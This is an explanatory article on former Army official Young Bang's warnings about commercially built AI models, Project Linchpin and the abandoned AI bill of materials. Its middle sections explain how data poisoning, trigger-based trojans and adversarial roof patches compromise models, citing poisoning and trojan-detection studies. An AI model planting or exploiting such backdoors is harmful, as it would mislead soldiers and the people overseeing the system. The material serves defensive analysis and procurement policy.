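# Young Bang on the Risks of Commercially Built and Tampered AI Models in the US Army

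## Who is Young Bang, and why did the Army want AI built by companies?

Young Bang is an American technology executive and former Army officer. From March 2022 until early 2025 he was the second-ranking civilian in the office that buys the US Army's equipment. In speeches and interviews during 2023 and 2024, he argued that the Army should adopt artificial intelligence (AI) models built by companies, but warned that these models could carry hidden weaknesses that an enemy might use, such as corrupted training data or secretly planted behaviour. A model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Bang usually called a model from outside the Army a "third-party algorithm". His first answer was to ask vendors for an inventory of what went into each model. After companies objected, he dropped the idea and turned to a framework for matching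 safeguards to risk, called #DefendAI.

### Career and office

Bang came to the United States from South Korea at the age of five. His parents supported the family on low-wage jobs, and he went to college at the US Military Academy at West Point, according to Hagan (2022), *The Army operates cutting-edge systems under new leadership*, an official Army profile. He graduated in 1993 with a degree in leadership and systems engineering and served as an Army officer until 1998. He then held two jobs in telecommunications and spent a year at KPMG Consulting. From 2002 to 2018 he worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, where he was a partner and senior vice president, and he spent three more years at a smaller firm, Atlas Research, according to *Young Bang*, a biography from the National Defense Industrial Association. He had spent far longer in business than in uniform, and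 he was at ease with contractors. In a 2024 speech covered in Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024), he told a room full of them, "Y'all are in the business of making money. We get that."

The Army appointed Bang principal deputy assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology on 8 March 2022, serving under Assistant Secretary Douglas Bush. Bush (2022) announced the appointment in *Congratulations to Our New PDASA* and gave Bang a major role in improving how the Army's buyers develop and update software, use data and develop AI. The *Plum Book* (2024), the Government Publishing Office's directory of federal leadership posts, lists Bang as a noncareer appointee, meaning that an administration had picked him and he could expect to leave with it.

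The Army put the office's portfolio at $170 billion across more than 550 programmes when a later assistant secretary took the oath in September 2025 (U.S. Army, *Brent G. Ingraham sworn in as Assistant Secretary of the Army*, 2025). The office directs how the Army develops and buys those systems, mostly through program managers, who answer for the cost, schedule and performance of a particular system. But Congress approves the money, and other Army organisations write the requirements that a system has to meet. When Bang described his risk framework in August 2024, he left the decision on whether a risky model should go into a weapon to commanders and others who would have the framework's results (Federal News Network, *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*).

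Bang also referred repeatedly to programs of record and requests for information (RFIs). A program of record has its own approved place in the military's long-range budget, which gives it steadier funding than an experiment. An RFI is a formal notice asking companies for facts or advice before the government decides what to buy.

### The case for outside models

Bang's argument started from the belief that "industry will do algorithm development better than us," as he told reporters in April 2024, according to Breaking Defense. He repeated the point at an Amazon Web Services conference that June, and in October he told an interviewer that companies would be "far better" at the work than the Army or the Defense Department, according to Osborn (2024), in *Army "100-Day" Plan to Harden AI Against Enemy Attacks*. He treated the matter as settled and did not compare an Army model with a commercial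 one in any of these accounts. Some of his audiences were contractors whose help he was asking for, though he was just as blunt with the press.

On 25 May 2023, Bang said that everyone was interested in AI and machine learning, but that only some people understood even machine learning. The Army needed industry, he said, because "there's not enough people in the Army". *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China* (2023), a Breaking Defense report on a speech he gave that August in Augusta, Georgia, includes the remark. In the speech, he added that the Army also wanted companies' algorithms in order to "catch up to China in this space". That amounts to admitting that the Army was behind, although the report does not specify how far behind or which military uses he had in mind. On this view, even if the Army could eventually train its own experts and build models as good as the commercial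 ones, doing so would take too long.

In return, the Army could offer data and missions. Bang said the Army might have to do additional training on military data sets that companies could not access. Such retraining continues a finished model's training on new examples, so that it adapts to an unfamiliar setting while keeping most of its general ability. In Federal News Network's *Army using ‘sprints’ to find stumbling blocks for AI in acquisition programs*, officials gave an example of why this is needed: an image-analysis model that has learned from perfect high-resolution video must now work with satellite pictures and passing cloud. Bharat Patel, who led the Army's main AI programme under Bang's office, said a model for Europe will not simply work in the Pacific, partly because "the trees are different".

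The Army's data was not ready either. Bang admitted that the Army had a huge amount of it and had not managed it well. In March 2024 the Army published the first full version of its Unified Data Reference Architecture, a set of standards that lets separate databases work together without merging them.

Bang therefore concluded that the Army should stop seeing itself as a rival to its suppliers. He told reporters in April 2024 that it would adopt commercial models directly into its programmes "so that we don't have to compete with them". In the same briefing he conceded the main argument for in-house development, that the Army can more easily keep out poisoned data and trojans (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) when it develops a model in an environment it owns. He did not propose ending in-house work, but he argued that the Army would lose too much by relying on it alone.

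The strength of Bang's argument for commercial models depends on how much of their quality survives the move to military data. Adoption saves years if most of it does, but if little does, the Army has to do much of the training itself, which requires the specialists Bang said it lacked. Either way, somebody in uniform or in the civil service has to choose the model, retrain it and judge whether it works. The Army has since partly met that need with a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, which it announced in U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. It has also continued to see its data as what it can offer companies. Col. Chris Anderson, by then the Army's project manager for data and AI, still described data as the service's "unique value proposition for industry" in U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting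 command and control*.

### Project Linchpin

Adopting and retraining models takes infrastructure, which the Army tried to build through Project Linchpin. The project grew out of a problem Anderson faced when he was responsible for TITAN, a ground system that collects sensor data and helps find targets. TITAN was required to use AI to lighten the analysts' load, but Anderson later recalled that he had no way to buy any. Some of his engineers proposed building a pipeline in 2022, and the idea soon spread from his office to the whole Army.

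Patel and Anderson's April 2024 Army slides, *Project Linchpin*, describe the work as a sequence. The Army gathers its data, and trusted workers label it, for instance by marking which objects in an image are vehicles. A model is then trained or retrained in a secure environment. Testers measure its performance and look for trojans. The model is then deployed to sensors and ground stations, and the results are used to improve the next version. Companies' models could enter this pipeline alongside the Army's own. Patel told reporters that Linchpin was "literally all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process. DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024) reported that the team had by then issued four requests for information and met more than 250 companies.

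On 27 September 2023 the Army announced the first contracts, to Booz Allen Hamilton, which Bang had left five years earlier, and the software company Red Hat. DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023) put their combined value at $2 million, for an initial six months with options of up to five years. The money paid for research into design principles that would let the Army trace a model's history, observe its operation and replace one company's component with another's.

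Mark Kitz, who then headed the Army's intelligence and sensor programmes, said in May 2023 that Linchpin's ambition made him "nervous" and that he wanted to confine it at first to specific problems and data sets, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Booz Allen, Red Hat $2M Project Linchpin artificial intelligence contract*. The budget still grew, mainly through the Army's research fund for small businesses. Volkwine and Lusher (2024), in *Accelerating the Army’s AI Strategy*, report nearly $10 million for five firms in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $45 million for the year after. They also credit Bang with a prize competition. In late 2023 he asked the Army's contest office to look for small companies that could defend AI against attack, and the office opened the competition that December with $370,000 in prizes.

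Press reports from 2023 onwards called Linchpin the Army's first AI program of record, though it did not yet have that status. The project entered the planning phase of the military's software-buying process in November 2023, and the Army expected it to gain formal status and full funding in 2026. But in October 2025, Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the intelligence and sensor office, said Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools". Minadeo (2025) adds in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* that the Army would fold it into its next-generation command network. Chaney did not expect the Army to abandon the capability. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) was still using the old name in November.

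### The 100-day and 500-day plans

Linchpin was to supply the infrastructure, but Bang also wanted to find the other obstacles to using AI in Army programmes. In March 2024 his office began a 100-day plan of short "sprints" to identify these obstacles and remove those it could. Defense One's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* describes the risk that comes with outside models as the chief worry. During this period, Patel's team trained some basic models, without concern for their performance, to learn which procedures and standards it would need once larger contracts arrived.

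The 100 days ended in June 2024, and a 500-day plan followed to put the findings into practice. One finding was that the Army needed companies' knowledge of how to secure AI, and at the end of July it issued an RFI on the #DefendAI framework. In August, Bang and Jennifer Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, added two efforts to the longer plan: #BreakAI, on testing, and #CounterAI, on adversaries' use of AI (*Break and counter*, Breaking Defense, 2024). The plan was due to run until about the end of 2025, and it continued after Bang left. *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* (Hepburn, 2025), an Army announcement from September 2025, still links a Linchpin contest to the AI Implementation Plan, the formal name for the whole effort.

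The table lists Bang's main public statements on the subject. Several outlets say his spring press briefing was on "Monday" without giving a date. DefenseScoop's account of the briefing, held at the Pentagon, is dated 22 April 2024, a Monday, so the date is reliable. The venue of his 16 October 2024 remarks is less certain. MeriTalk gives only the date, but *Accelerating Army Digital Transformation* (Flisi, 2024) reports that he spoke that month at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA).

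| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | Technical Exchange Meeting X, Philadelphia | Possible AI bill of materials; shortage of AI expertise |
| 15 August 2023 | TechNet Augusta, Georgia | AI bill of materials; catching up with China |
| 22 April 2024 | Press briefing, Pentagon | 100-day plan; outside models; AI summary card |
| 22 May 2024 | DefenseTalks, Washington | #DefendAI |
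| 26 June 2024 | Amazon Web Services summit, Washington | Adopting third-party algorithms; coming RFIs |
| 21 August 2024 | TechNet Augusta, Georgia | 500-day plan; #BreakAI and #CounterAI |
| 11 October 2024 (publication) | Interview with Warrior Maven | #DefendAI; Linchpin's place in the budget |
| 16 October 2024 | Probably the AUSA annual meeting, Washington | The three AI efforts |

### After Bang

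Bang had left the Pentagon by March 2025, after nearly three years. That month Safe Pro Group, a company whose AI searches drone imagery for landmines and unexploded shells, made him chairman of a new strategic advisory board. ExecutiveBiz's *Young Bang Appointed as Strategic Advisory Board Chair of Safe Pro* describes the job as pressing for the use of the company's product in US military systems, so he now had a commercial interest in the kind of adoption he had urged while at the Pentagon. Lyons-Burt (2025), in *Young Bang Has Left DOD*, advertised a keynote speech on 20 March 2025 in which Bang would talk candidly about AI. The press does not seem to have covered that speech, and his last reported remarks on the risks of outside models appear to be from October 2024.

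The Army's preference for outside products grew stronger after Bang left. In a memo dated 22 July 2026 and published in August, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told program managers to look first for commercial software, then for commercial software that a vendor could configure for the Army. Custom development was to be "extremely rare". The memo replaced a March 2024 software directive that Bang and Swanson had championed. The new memo covers software in general, and the published accounts mention no separate rule for AI models. Driscoll also favoured speed in testing what the Army buys. MeriTalk reports that he called for more automated testing and told the Army's test organisations to accept vendors' own test data "when feasible". Bang had also wanted the Army to use companies' models, but he wanted it to be able to test them itself.

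## What did Bang say could go wrong with a commercial model, and how real is the danger?

Bang named the dangers of outside models several times but rarely described them. On 25 May 2023 he told reporters that the Army wanted to look inside companies' algorithms because of "risk like Trojans, triggers, poison data sets, or prompting of unintentional outcomes," according to C4ISRNET. At his April 2024 press briefing he listed "poisoned datasets, adversarial attacks, Trojans," as quoted by Defense One. In June 2024 he asked companies to look for poisoned data sets, version control problems and Trojan-horse malware, according to a reporter's paraphrase in Defense One's *Army to seek industry help on AI*.

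Poisoned data and trojans appear in all three lists. A trigger is part of a trojan, not a separate danger. Version control means tracking which copy of a model is in use and what has changed since it was last tested. Losing track could let a tampered copy pass for the approved one, though it is not itself an attack. Bang did not explain whether "prompting of unintentional outcomes" meant instructions that make a chatbot misbehave or any input that produces a wrong answer. "Trojan-horse malware" is misleading for AI models because malware is a harmful program, whereas a trojan usually sits in a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A virus scanner has no harmful program to find there.

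In these accounts, Bang did not describe an incident, give an example of a trigger or estimate how likely an attack was. That is perhaps unsurprising from an acquisition official talking to reporters and contractors, but it means the evidence has to come from other sources.

Bang gave his most dramatic warning in October 2024, when Osborn raised the idea of AI that would defend against drones and missiles with no human in the decision. Bang replied that people could repurpose such a system, and that without protection it would become "a vulnerability that could be taken over". This goes further than the dangers on his lists. An enemy who had planted a trojan might get the system to ignore a marked drone or treat a friendly one as hostile, but could not use the trojan to control the system. Taking control of a launcher would require ordinary hacking of its computers or radio links. Bang's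 worry about autonomy was better founded, since no human would be there to overrule a mistake.

Suppose the Army buys a model that recognises vehicles in drone images. The model draws a box around each vehicle and labels it a tank, truck or car. A soldier watches the result on a screen.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning happens at the start, while the company is collecting aerial photographs and paying people to label the vehicles in them. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its labels match theirs, so an attacker who can add photographs or change labels can change what the model learns. The attacker may not need to break in, because developers take much of their data from public sources. If enough of the tanks in the data are labelled "truck", the model will later label tanks as trucks, and the soldier will have no obvious way to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

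An error that common should show up when the Army tests the model on images it trusts, but an attacker can tie the error to something rare. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an account of a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that rely on an everyday feature such as a red car. The attacker mislabels a small share of the pictures that contain it, without altering the pictures. The report also cites work in which no single training image looked suspicious.

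Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That would protect large models, because even a small percentage of an enormous data set is a lot of material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

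One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at all four sizes, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The team trained 72 models, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller data sets that developers use to adapt a finished model, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

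So a company cannot rely on the size of its data for protection. An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that one could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text of Wikipedia, which many developers use. A useful military attack would be harder than making a model produce gibberish. The team did not test image models, or whether the planted behaviour would survive the further training that companies normally give a language model before release. In a separate test, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect.

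Jennifer Swanson, Bang's colleague, made a much broader claim at a conference in April 2024. She said any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today," according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. The article discusses her remark alongside chatbots' tendency to absorb misinformation and racism online, which are bad data but not necessarily sabotage. If she meant deliberate tampering, the later experiments make it plausible for any given model, but they do not show that anyone has tampered with one, let alone all of them.

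Swanson thought the language models could be fixed by training them on verified military data behind a firewall. She was "more concerned" about "regular" AI, the algorithms that soldiers would use to make decisions in battle. The vehicle model is one of these. She argued that bad data or a trojan would do far more harm there, though she did not think the Army's own data was poisoned at the time. Ranking the dangers by their consequences is reasonable, but the large poisoning experiment tested language models, and its results may not apply to a vehicle detector trained on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of images.

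### Trojans

Attackers most often plant a trojan by poisoning the training data. An attacker with access to the finished model can also alter its weights or build the trojan into its structure. The attacker could therefore be someone who never touches the training data, such as a vendor's employee or someone who replaces the model file on its way to the Army.

In the drone example, the attacker picks a symbol and makes the model label any vehicle painted with it as a car. The model performs normally when the symbol is absent, so testing it on ordinary images won't reveal the trojan. Months later, the enemy paints the symbol on its tanks, and the soldier sees them labelled as cars while every other label on the screen is correct. The attacker needs influence over both the model before delivery and what the drone photographs.

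The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether a buyer could detect a trojan in a model that someone else had trained. The Army would be in the same position when buying a commercial model. Test teams trained sets of clean and trojaned models, then ran researchers' detectors on models the researchers had not seen.

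The results closest to the drone example come from ODSCAN, a scanner for models that find objects in images. It searches for a patch that makes the model change an object's label when the patch appears near it, then uses the patch's strength to estimate whether somebody planted the weakness. Reese and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, of which 290 contained trojans. Older methods, adapted from simpler image models, reached 0.61. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per model, while some existing scanners took an average of 50 hours.

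This is a good result, and it suggests that buyers have some defence against trojans. But nearly half of the test models contained trojans, and the proportion among models the Army would encounter is presumably far lower. If one model in a hundred had a trojan and the scanner misclassified 6 per cent of both clean and trojaned models, it would raise about six false alarms for every trojan it caught.

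TrojAI had problems with false alarms throughout. Models pick up accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch can fool even an untampered object detector more than half the time. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". An enemy who found one could exploit it, so the Army might want to know about it even if nobody planted it.

The detectors also tended to overfit to the models their makers had tuned them on. They worked fairly well when the model design changed but were very sensitive to training settings. Researchers in the programme devised a way to make trojans that evade scanners which reconstruct the trigger.

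One trojan detector achieved a perfect score in a language-model round, yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". The models in that round had 7 billion weights, and their triggers and planted responses were fixed sentences. The programme did not test larger models or agents that act on their own, and newer triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. A model that detects vehicles is easier to deal with. Even so, a buyer who finds a trojan in one may have to throw the model away, because the programme's teams could reduce a trojan's effect but could not be sure they had removed it.

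### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack happens after the Army has fielded the system and requires no tampering with the model. The attacker has to control something in front of the camera, in this case the vehicle or the ground around it. A computed pattern on a tank's roof lowers the model's confidence that the picture contains a vehicle, so the soldier sees a tank in the video with no box around it, possibly with an odd coloured panel on top. To design the pattern, the attacker usually needs the model itself or a similar one to practise on.

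These patterns can work very well in digital tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a car detector for overhead images, assuming the attacker knew everything about it. Strips around the car worked best digitally, cutting the detector's score for the presence of an object by 86 per cent on average. Woo and Lee then printed the patterns and placed them on and around real cars. Outdoors, a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres did better than the strips, so an attacker who relied on the digital tests would have chosen the wrong pattern.

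In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed vehicle-roof decals to allow for the limited colours a printer can reproduce, the limited flat space on a roof, and the fine detail a camera loses at altitude. Each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was only about 36 pixels wide. They compared each decal with a control of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against object detectors came from putting anything at all on the roof. The adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

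The decals did somewhat better in simulation against models that outline a vehicle pixel by pixel. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in a physical trial with printed decals, but the trial could not rule out a success rate as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent they had simulated. They report that in earlier field tests, one team got patches on and near cars to work against an overhead detector, while another concluded that the real-world threat might be lower than researchers had thought.

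*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives higher success rates, of 66 to 73 per cent against three groups of models, but the target was a 1:18 scale model car covered in printed film. Many adversarial patterns are also easy for people to notice, as *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on camouflage to hide people from drones, points out. A soldier at the screen might therefore spot a tank that the model had missed, but the autonomous systems that worried Bang would not have that check.

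An enemy could cheaply try using a printed pattern against the Army, but the pattern would be unreliable, at least when viewed from the air.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories or small outdoor trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said in its programme description *SABER* that the security risks of AI systems in battle "remain largely unknown" and that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The agency announced SABER in March 2025 in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*. It planned to spend 24 months building a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, and testing it against military AI in realistic conditions.

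The plan was to start with self-driving ground vehicles and move on to drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. These attacks are more likely than a pattern on a roof to lead to the takeover Bang described.

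Military systems also have defences that a single-camera experiment leaves out. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether fooling one sensor would be enough, given that the ground vehicle carried colour cameras and laser ranging and the drone carried colour and thermal cameras. The agency replied that the red team would have to consider several sensors. A printed pattern that hides a tank from a colour camera may not hide its heat. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

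Poisoning has a longer public record, though not against fielded weapons. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) calls it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four main cases. The first is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users turned against its makers' intentions in 2016. The second is the manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of images. In the third, a Russian-linked network placed misleading material where language models might absorb it. The fourth is a research study on corrupted data about doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. These cases support Bang's worry about public data.

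There is plainly military interest in such attacks. Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI. He thought the country was itself "particularly vulnerable" to the same tactic because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. His military examples are hypothetical. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026), Army researchers were still asking industry in March 2026 how to identify poisoned data and manipulated inputs, and they will accept proposals until 2031. An army that discovered sabotage would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence of safety.

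### How much does an Army-owned environment help?

Bang conceded that in-house development has an advantage, saying "it's easier to do" in "a controlled, trusted environment". The published quotation has a gap just before this remark, but "it" most likely means managing the risks he listed.

Bang was right about a model the Army builds from scratch. The Army chooses the drone images, its own people label them, and it decides who has access to the weights. An outsider would struggle to add photographs, change labels or swap in a different version of the model. Keeping the weights secret also makes adversarial patterns harder to design. In Woo and Lee's experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

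Bang wanted the Army to adopt models from outside, and those models could already contain trojans. Reese and colleagues cite early work in which trojans in image models survived retraining for a new task. In a later attack, researchers tampered with an encoder, the reusable part of a model that turns an image into features, and the trojan carried over to models built on it for several tasks. The Army could therefore retrain the vehicle model on its own footage, in a secure facility, and still leave the trojan in place. Retraining might also weaken the trojan, as clean text did in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the Army could not assume either outcome.

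In his October interview, Bang mentioned a middle course in which companies would develop algorithms in the Army's environment with its data. The Army could then watch the training, and its data would not have to leave. But this would address inherited trojans only if the company trained the model from scratch, and much of what the Army hoped to gain from a company was its existing model.

Public data carries risks, and so does the Army's own footage. An enemy can choose what to park in front of a drone, and Project Linchpin could add the resulting images to the training data for the model's next version. The enemy could not simply change an image's label from "tank" to "truck", but research on tampered training images that look normal suggests that checking each picture and its label may not be enough.

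Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can plant triggers and that tampering can happen during development on an organisation's own premises. Conti, considering the attacker's perspective, judged that a compromised engineer would offer the best chance of success but carry the highest risk.

Owning the training environment protects the Army least against adversarial attacks, which the enemy can carry out by putting a pattern on the roof of its own tank. If the Army's model is based on one that anyone can buy or download, the enemy can test patterns on the original. A pattern that works there might still fail against the Army's version because, as Shrestha and colleagues point out, a patch designed against one detector does not necessarily work on another.

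## Should vendors have to disclose how their models were made?

Retraining a company's model in a secure Army facility may leave a trojan in place, so Bang's first remedy was to ask vendors what had gone into the model. On 25 May 2023 he told reporters that the Army was "toying with the notion of an AI BOM", or AI bill of materials. It would list a model's ingredients and their origins. C4ISRNET reported that he had discussed the idea with AI companies at the same conference, but he did not share their responses.

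Bang borrowed the idea from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. A drone's control program might use a free library to decode video, and that library might depend on several others. When someone finds a security hole in one of them, a buyer with SBOMs can search for the library's name to see which systems contain it, instead of having to ask every supplier. *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*, a 2023 article from the law firm Wiley, says many firms realised they needed such lists because of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates.

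Bang also compared the plan with the Army's efforts to secure its supply of "semiconductors, components, subcomponents". The comparison works for a base model or data set that a vendor has bought, because each has a supplier, as a chip does. It is weaker for data gathered from the web, because a collection of a million photographs may come from thousands of people, and its compiler may not know who most of them are.

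### From "critical" to a baseball card

In August 2023 Bang called AI BOMs "critical for us". He also invited companies to object, saying they might reply "that's basically RIP" depending on what the Army asked for. Breaking Defense printed "RIP", but Bang may have said "our IP", since he was discussing intellectual property in the same speech.

On 30 October 2023, the Army office running Project Linchpin asked companies for advice on an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) in PEO IEW&S's *Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023). Companies had until 1 December to reply in up to seven pages. Replying was voluntary and would not affect their ability to bid for later work. The Army does not appear to have made the AI BOM a condition of any contract.

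On 22 April 2024 Bang announced that the Army was working on an "AI summary card" instead of an AI bill of materials. He compared it to a baseball card, which lists a player's main statistics. It would have "certain stats about the algorithm, its intended usage and those types of things", according to *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024). Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* declared the bill of materials dead. Bang put it more gently, saying that companies' feedback had "adjusted our thoughts".

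The Army does not appear to have issued the card. Swanson's *The Calculus of Caution* (December 2024) describes the Army's new risk framework at length but does not mention a card.

### What the Army would have asked for

The draft AI BOM had three parts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative*. The first was an SBOM for the software used to build and check the model. The second described the model, including its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), training data, intended use and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). The third covered the "lineage and pedigree" of the data, meaning where it came from and what people had done to it since.

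The table below illustrates an AI BOM for the drone model that labels tanks, trucks and cars. Every entry is invented, and the right-hand column is a guess at what a summary card might have kept, since Bang gave little detail.

| Item | Imagined AI BOM entry | Possible summary card entry |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | Training framework, version 2.3; image-decoding library, version 1.8; 41 others | None |
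| Architecture | Object detector with 40 million weights, built on a free image encoder downloaded in March 2023 | Object detector |
| Properties | Found 92 per cent of tanks in the vendor's own test | Found 92 per cent of tanks in the vendor's own test |
| Settings | 60 passes through the data; images 1,024 pixels wide | None |
| Training data | 110,000 photographs from release 5 of a public collection; 40,000 bought from a survey company | 150,000 aerial photographs |
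| Data lineage | Digital fingerprint of each data set; labels added by a contractor; blurred images removed; source of 30,000 photographs unknown | None |
| Intended use | Daylight, from 100 to 400 metres up; not for snow | Daylight, from 100 to 400 metres up; not for snow |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

If researchers discovered a year later that someone had slipped mislabelled tanks into release 5 of the public collection, the Army could use the AI BOMs it had on file to find every model trained on that release and withdraw or retest it. The summary card would show only that the vehicle model was trained on aerial photographs, so the Army would have to ask each vendor and wait for an answer.

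Before the discovery, though, the AI BOM would not have revealed the problem. The fingerprint would have matched because the vendor computed it from a file that was already poisoned. The size of the data set would also have looked normal if the attacker needed only a few hundred poisoned examples, as in the language-model experiment by Souly and colleagues. And a vendor or employee who had planted the trojan deliberately would be very unlikely to list it.

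The AI BOM would therefore have been most useful after someone found a problem. It might also have helped a little beforehand by showing the Army that nobody knew where 30,000 of the photographs came from.

### Trade secrets and burden

Press accounts do not name the companies that objected, and their arguments are reported second-hand by Bang, reporters and lawyers. The companies' main concern was intellectual property. Much of a model's commercial value lies in which data the developer chose, how it cleaned them and which settings worked. According to the Wiley article, companies could reasonably fear that the Army would reverse-engineer their algorithms or let a competitor get hold of them.

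The same article said vendors would have to hand over "the underlying data and algorithms". That goes further than the Army's draft, which called for a description of the data and model. But a competitor who obtained the full entry in the table could learn a good deal about how to copy the model without seeing any of the photographs.

Bang repeatedly denied that the Army wanted companies' secrets. According to Demarest, he told an audience in August 2023 that the Army would not reverse-engineer a product to put its maker out of business, adding, "Why would the government do that?" In April 2024 he again said the Army's purpose was to understand security risks.

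These replies addressed the Army's intentions but not the danger of a leak. Vendors also had some reason to be wary of telling the Army how they built their models, because Project Linchpin was making it easier for the Army to switch suppliers.

The other complaint was about the work involved in producing the proposed lists, which Breaking Defense described as "exhaustive and potentially burdensome". Bang does not seem to have publicly estimated their cost, but one company that answered the Army's request did.

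### What Trail of Bits advised

Trail of Bits, a security firm that builds SBOM tools, supported the idea. In Brown, Travers and Khlaaf's *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, the firm called the AI BOM a natural extension of existing bills of materials and urged the Pentagon to adapt those bills before AI models became widespread. It warned against treating a model as ordinary software, since a model's behaviour also depends on how developers collect, label and process the data.

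Some attacks would not show up even in a careful list. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can poison a model by controlling the order in which it receives its training data, so two vendors could list the same photographs and one of their models could still be compromised. An attacker can also exploit the step that compresses a finished model, which the Army might need to fit the vehicle model onto a drone's small computer. A list would also not cover a model that another company controls and the vendor uses over the internet.

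They recommended adding details to the AI BOM about how people labelled the data, each change to it, the security of the systems that handled it, and hardware such as graphics processors. They also wanted the Army to combine the AI BOM with other safeguards, including digital signatures on data and models, searches for unusual data, and checks on the computers used for training.

They judged that writing a complete AI BOM by hand would cost too much for all but trivial systems. This is partly because the vendor may not have the facts, having started with another company's model or bought its data. They estimated that developing automatic tools would cost $2 million to $4 million, after which each AI BOM would cost almost nothing. A database of known AI weaknesses to check the AI BOMs against would add a similar cost.

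Trail of Bits might have hoped to win some of that work, but even twice the estimate would have been small compared with what the Army's small-business research fund expected to spend on Linchpin the following year. Time was the bigger obstacle. In February 2024, the firm said in its public summary, *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, that practical tools for tracing data were "still years away". Two months later Bang backed down. If he had insisted, many vendors would have had to compile the lists by hand, and some could not have completed them however much they spent.

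### Could testing replace disclosure?

After dropping the AI BOM, Bang turned to building the Army's own ability to test models. An advantage of testing is that it does not depend on what the vendor knows or is willing to admit, so a scanner might find a trojan that the vendor never noticed.

But testers need some of the same information. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI in military systems, calls for an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data. Otherwise a model could score well on images it had already seen in training. The Army could photograph new vehicles, but to use existing images it would need to know which ones the vendor had used. The manual also requires documentation of how people prepared the data, along with its "pedigree" and history. It took effect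 eight months after Bang's retreat and requires some of the information he had stopped asking vendors to supply. It does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots.

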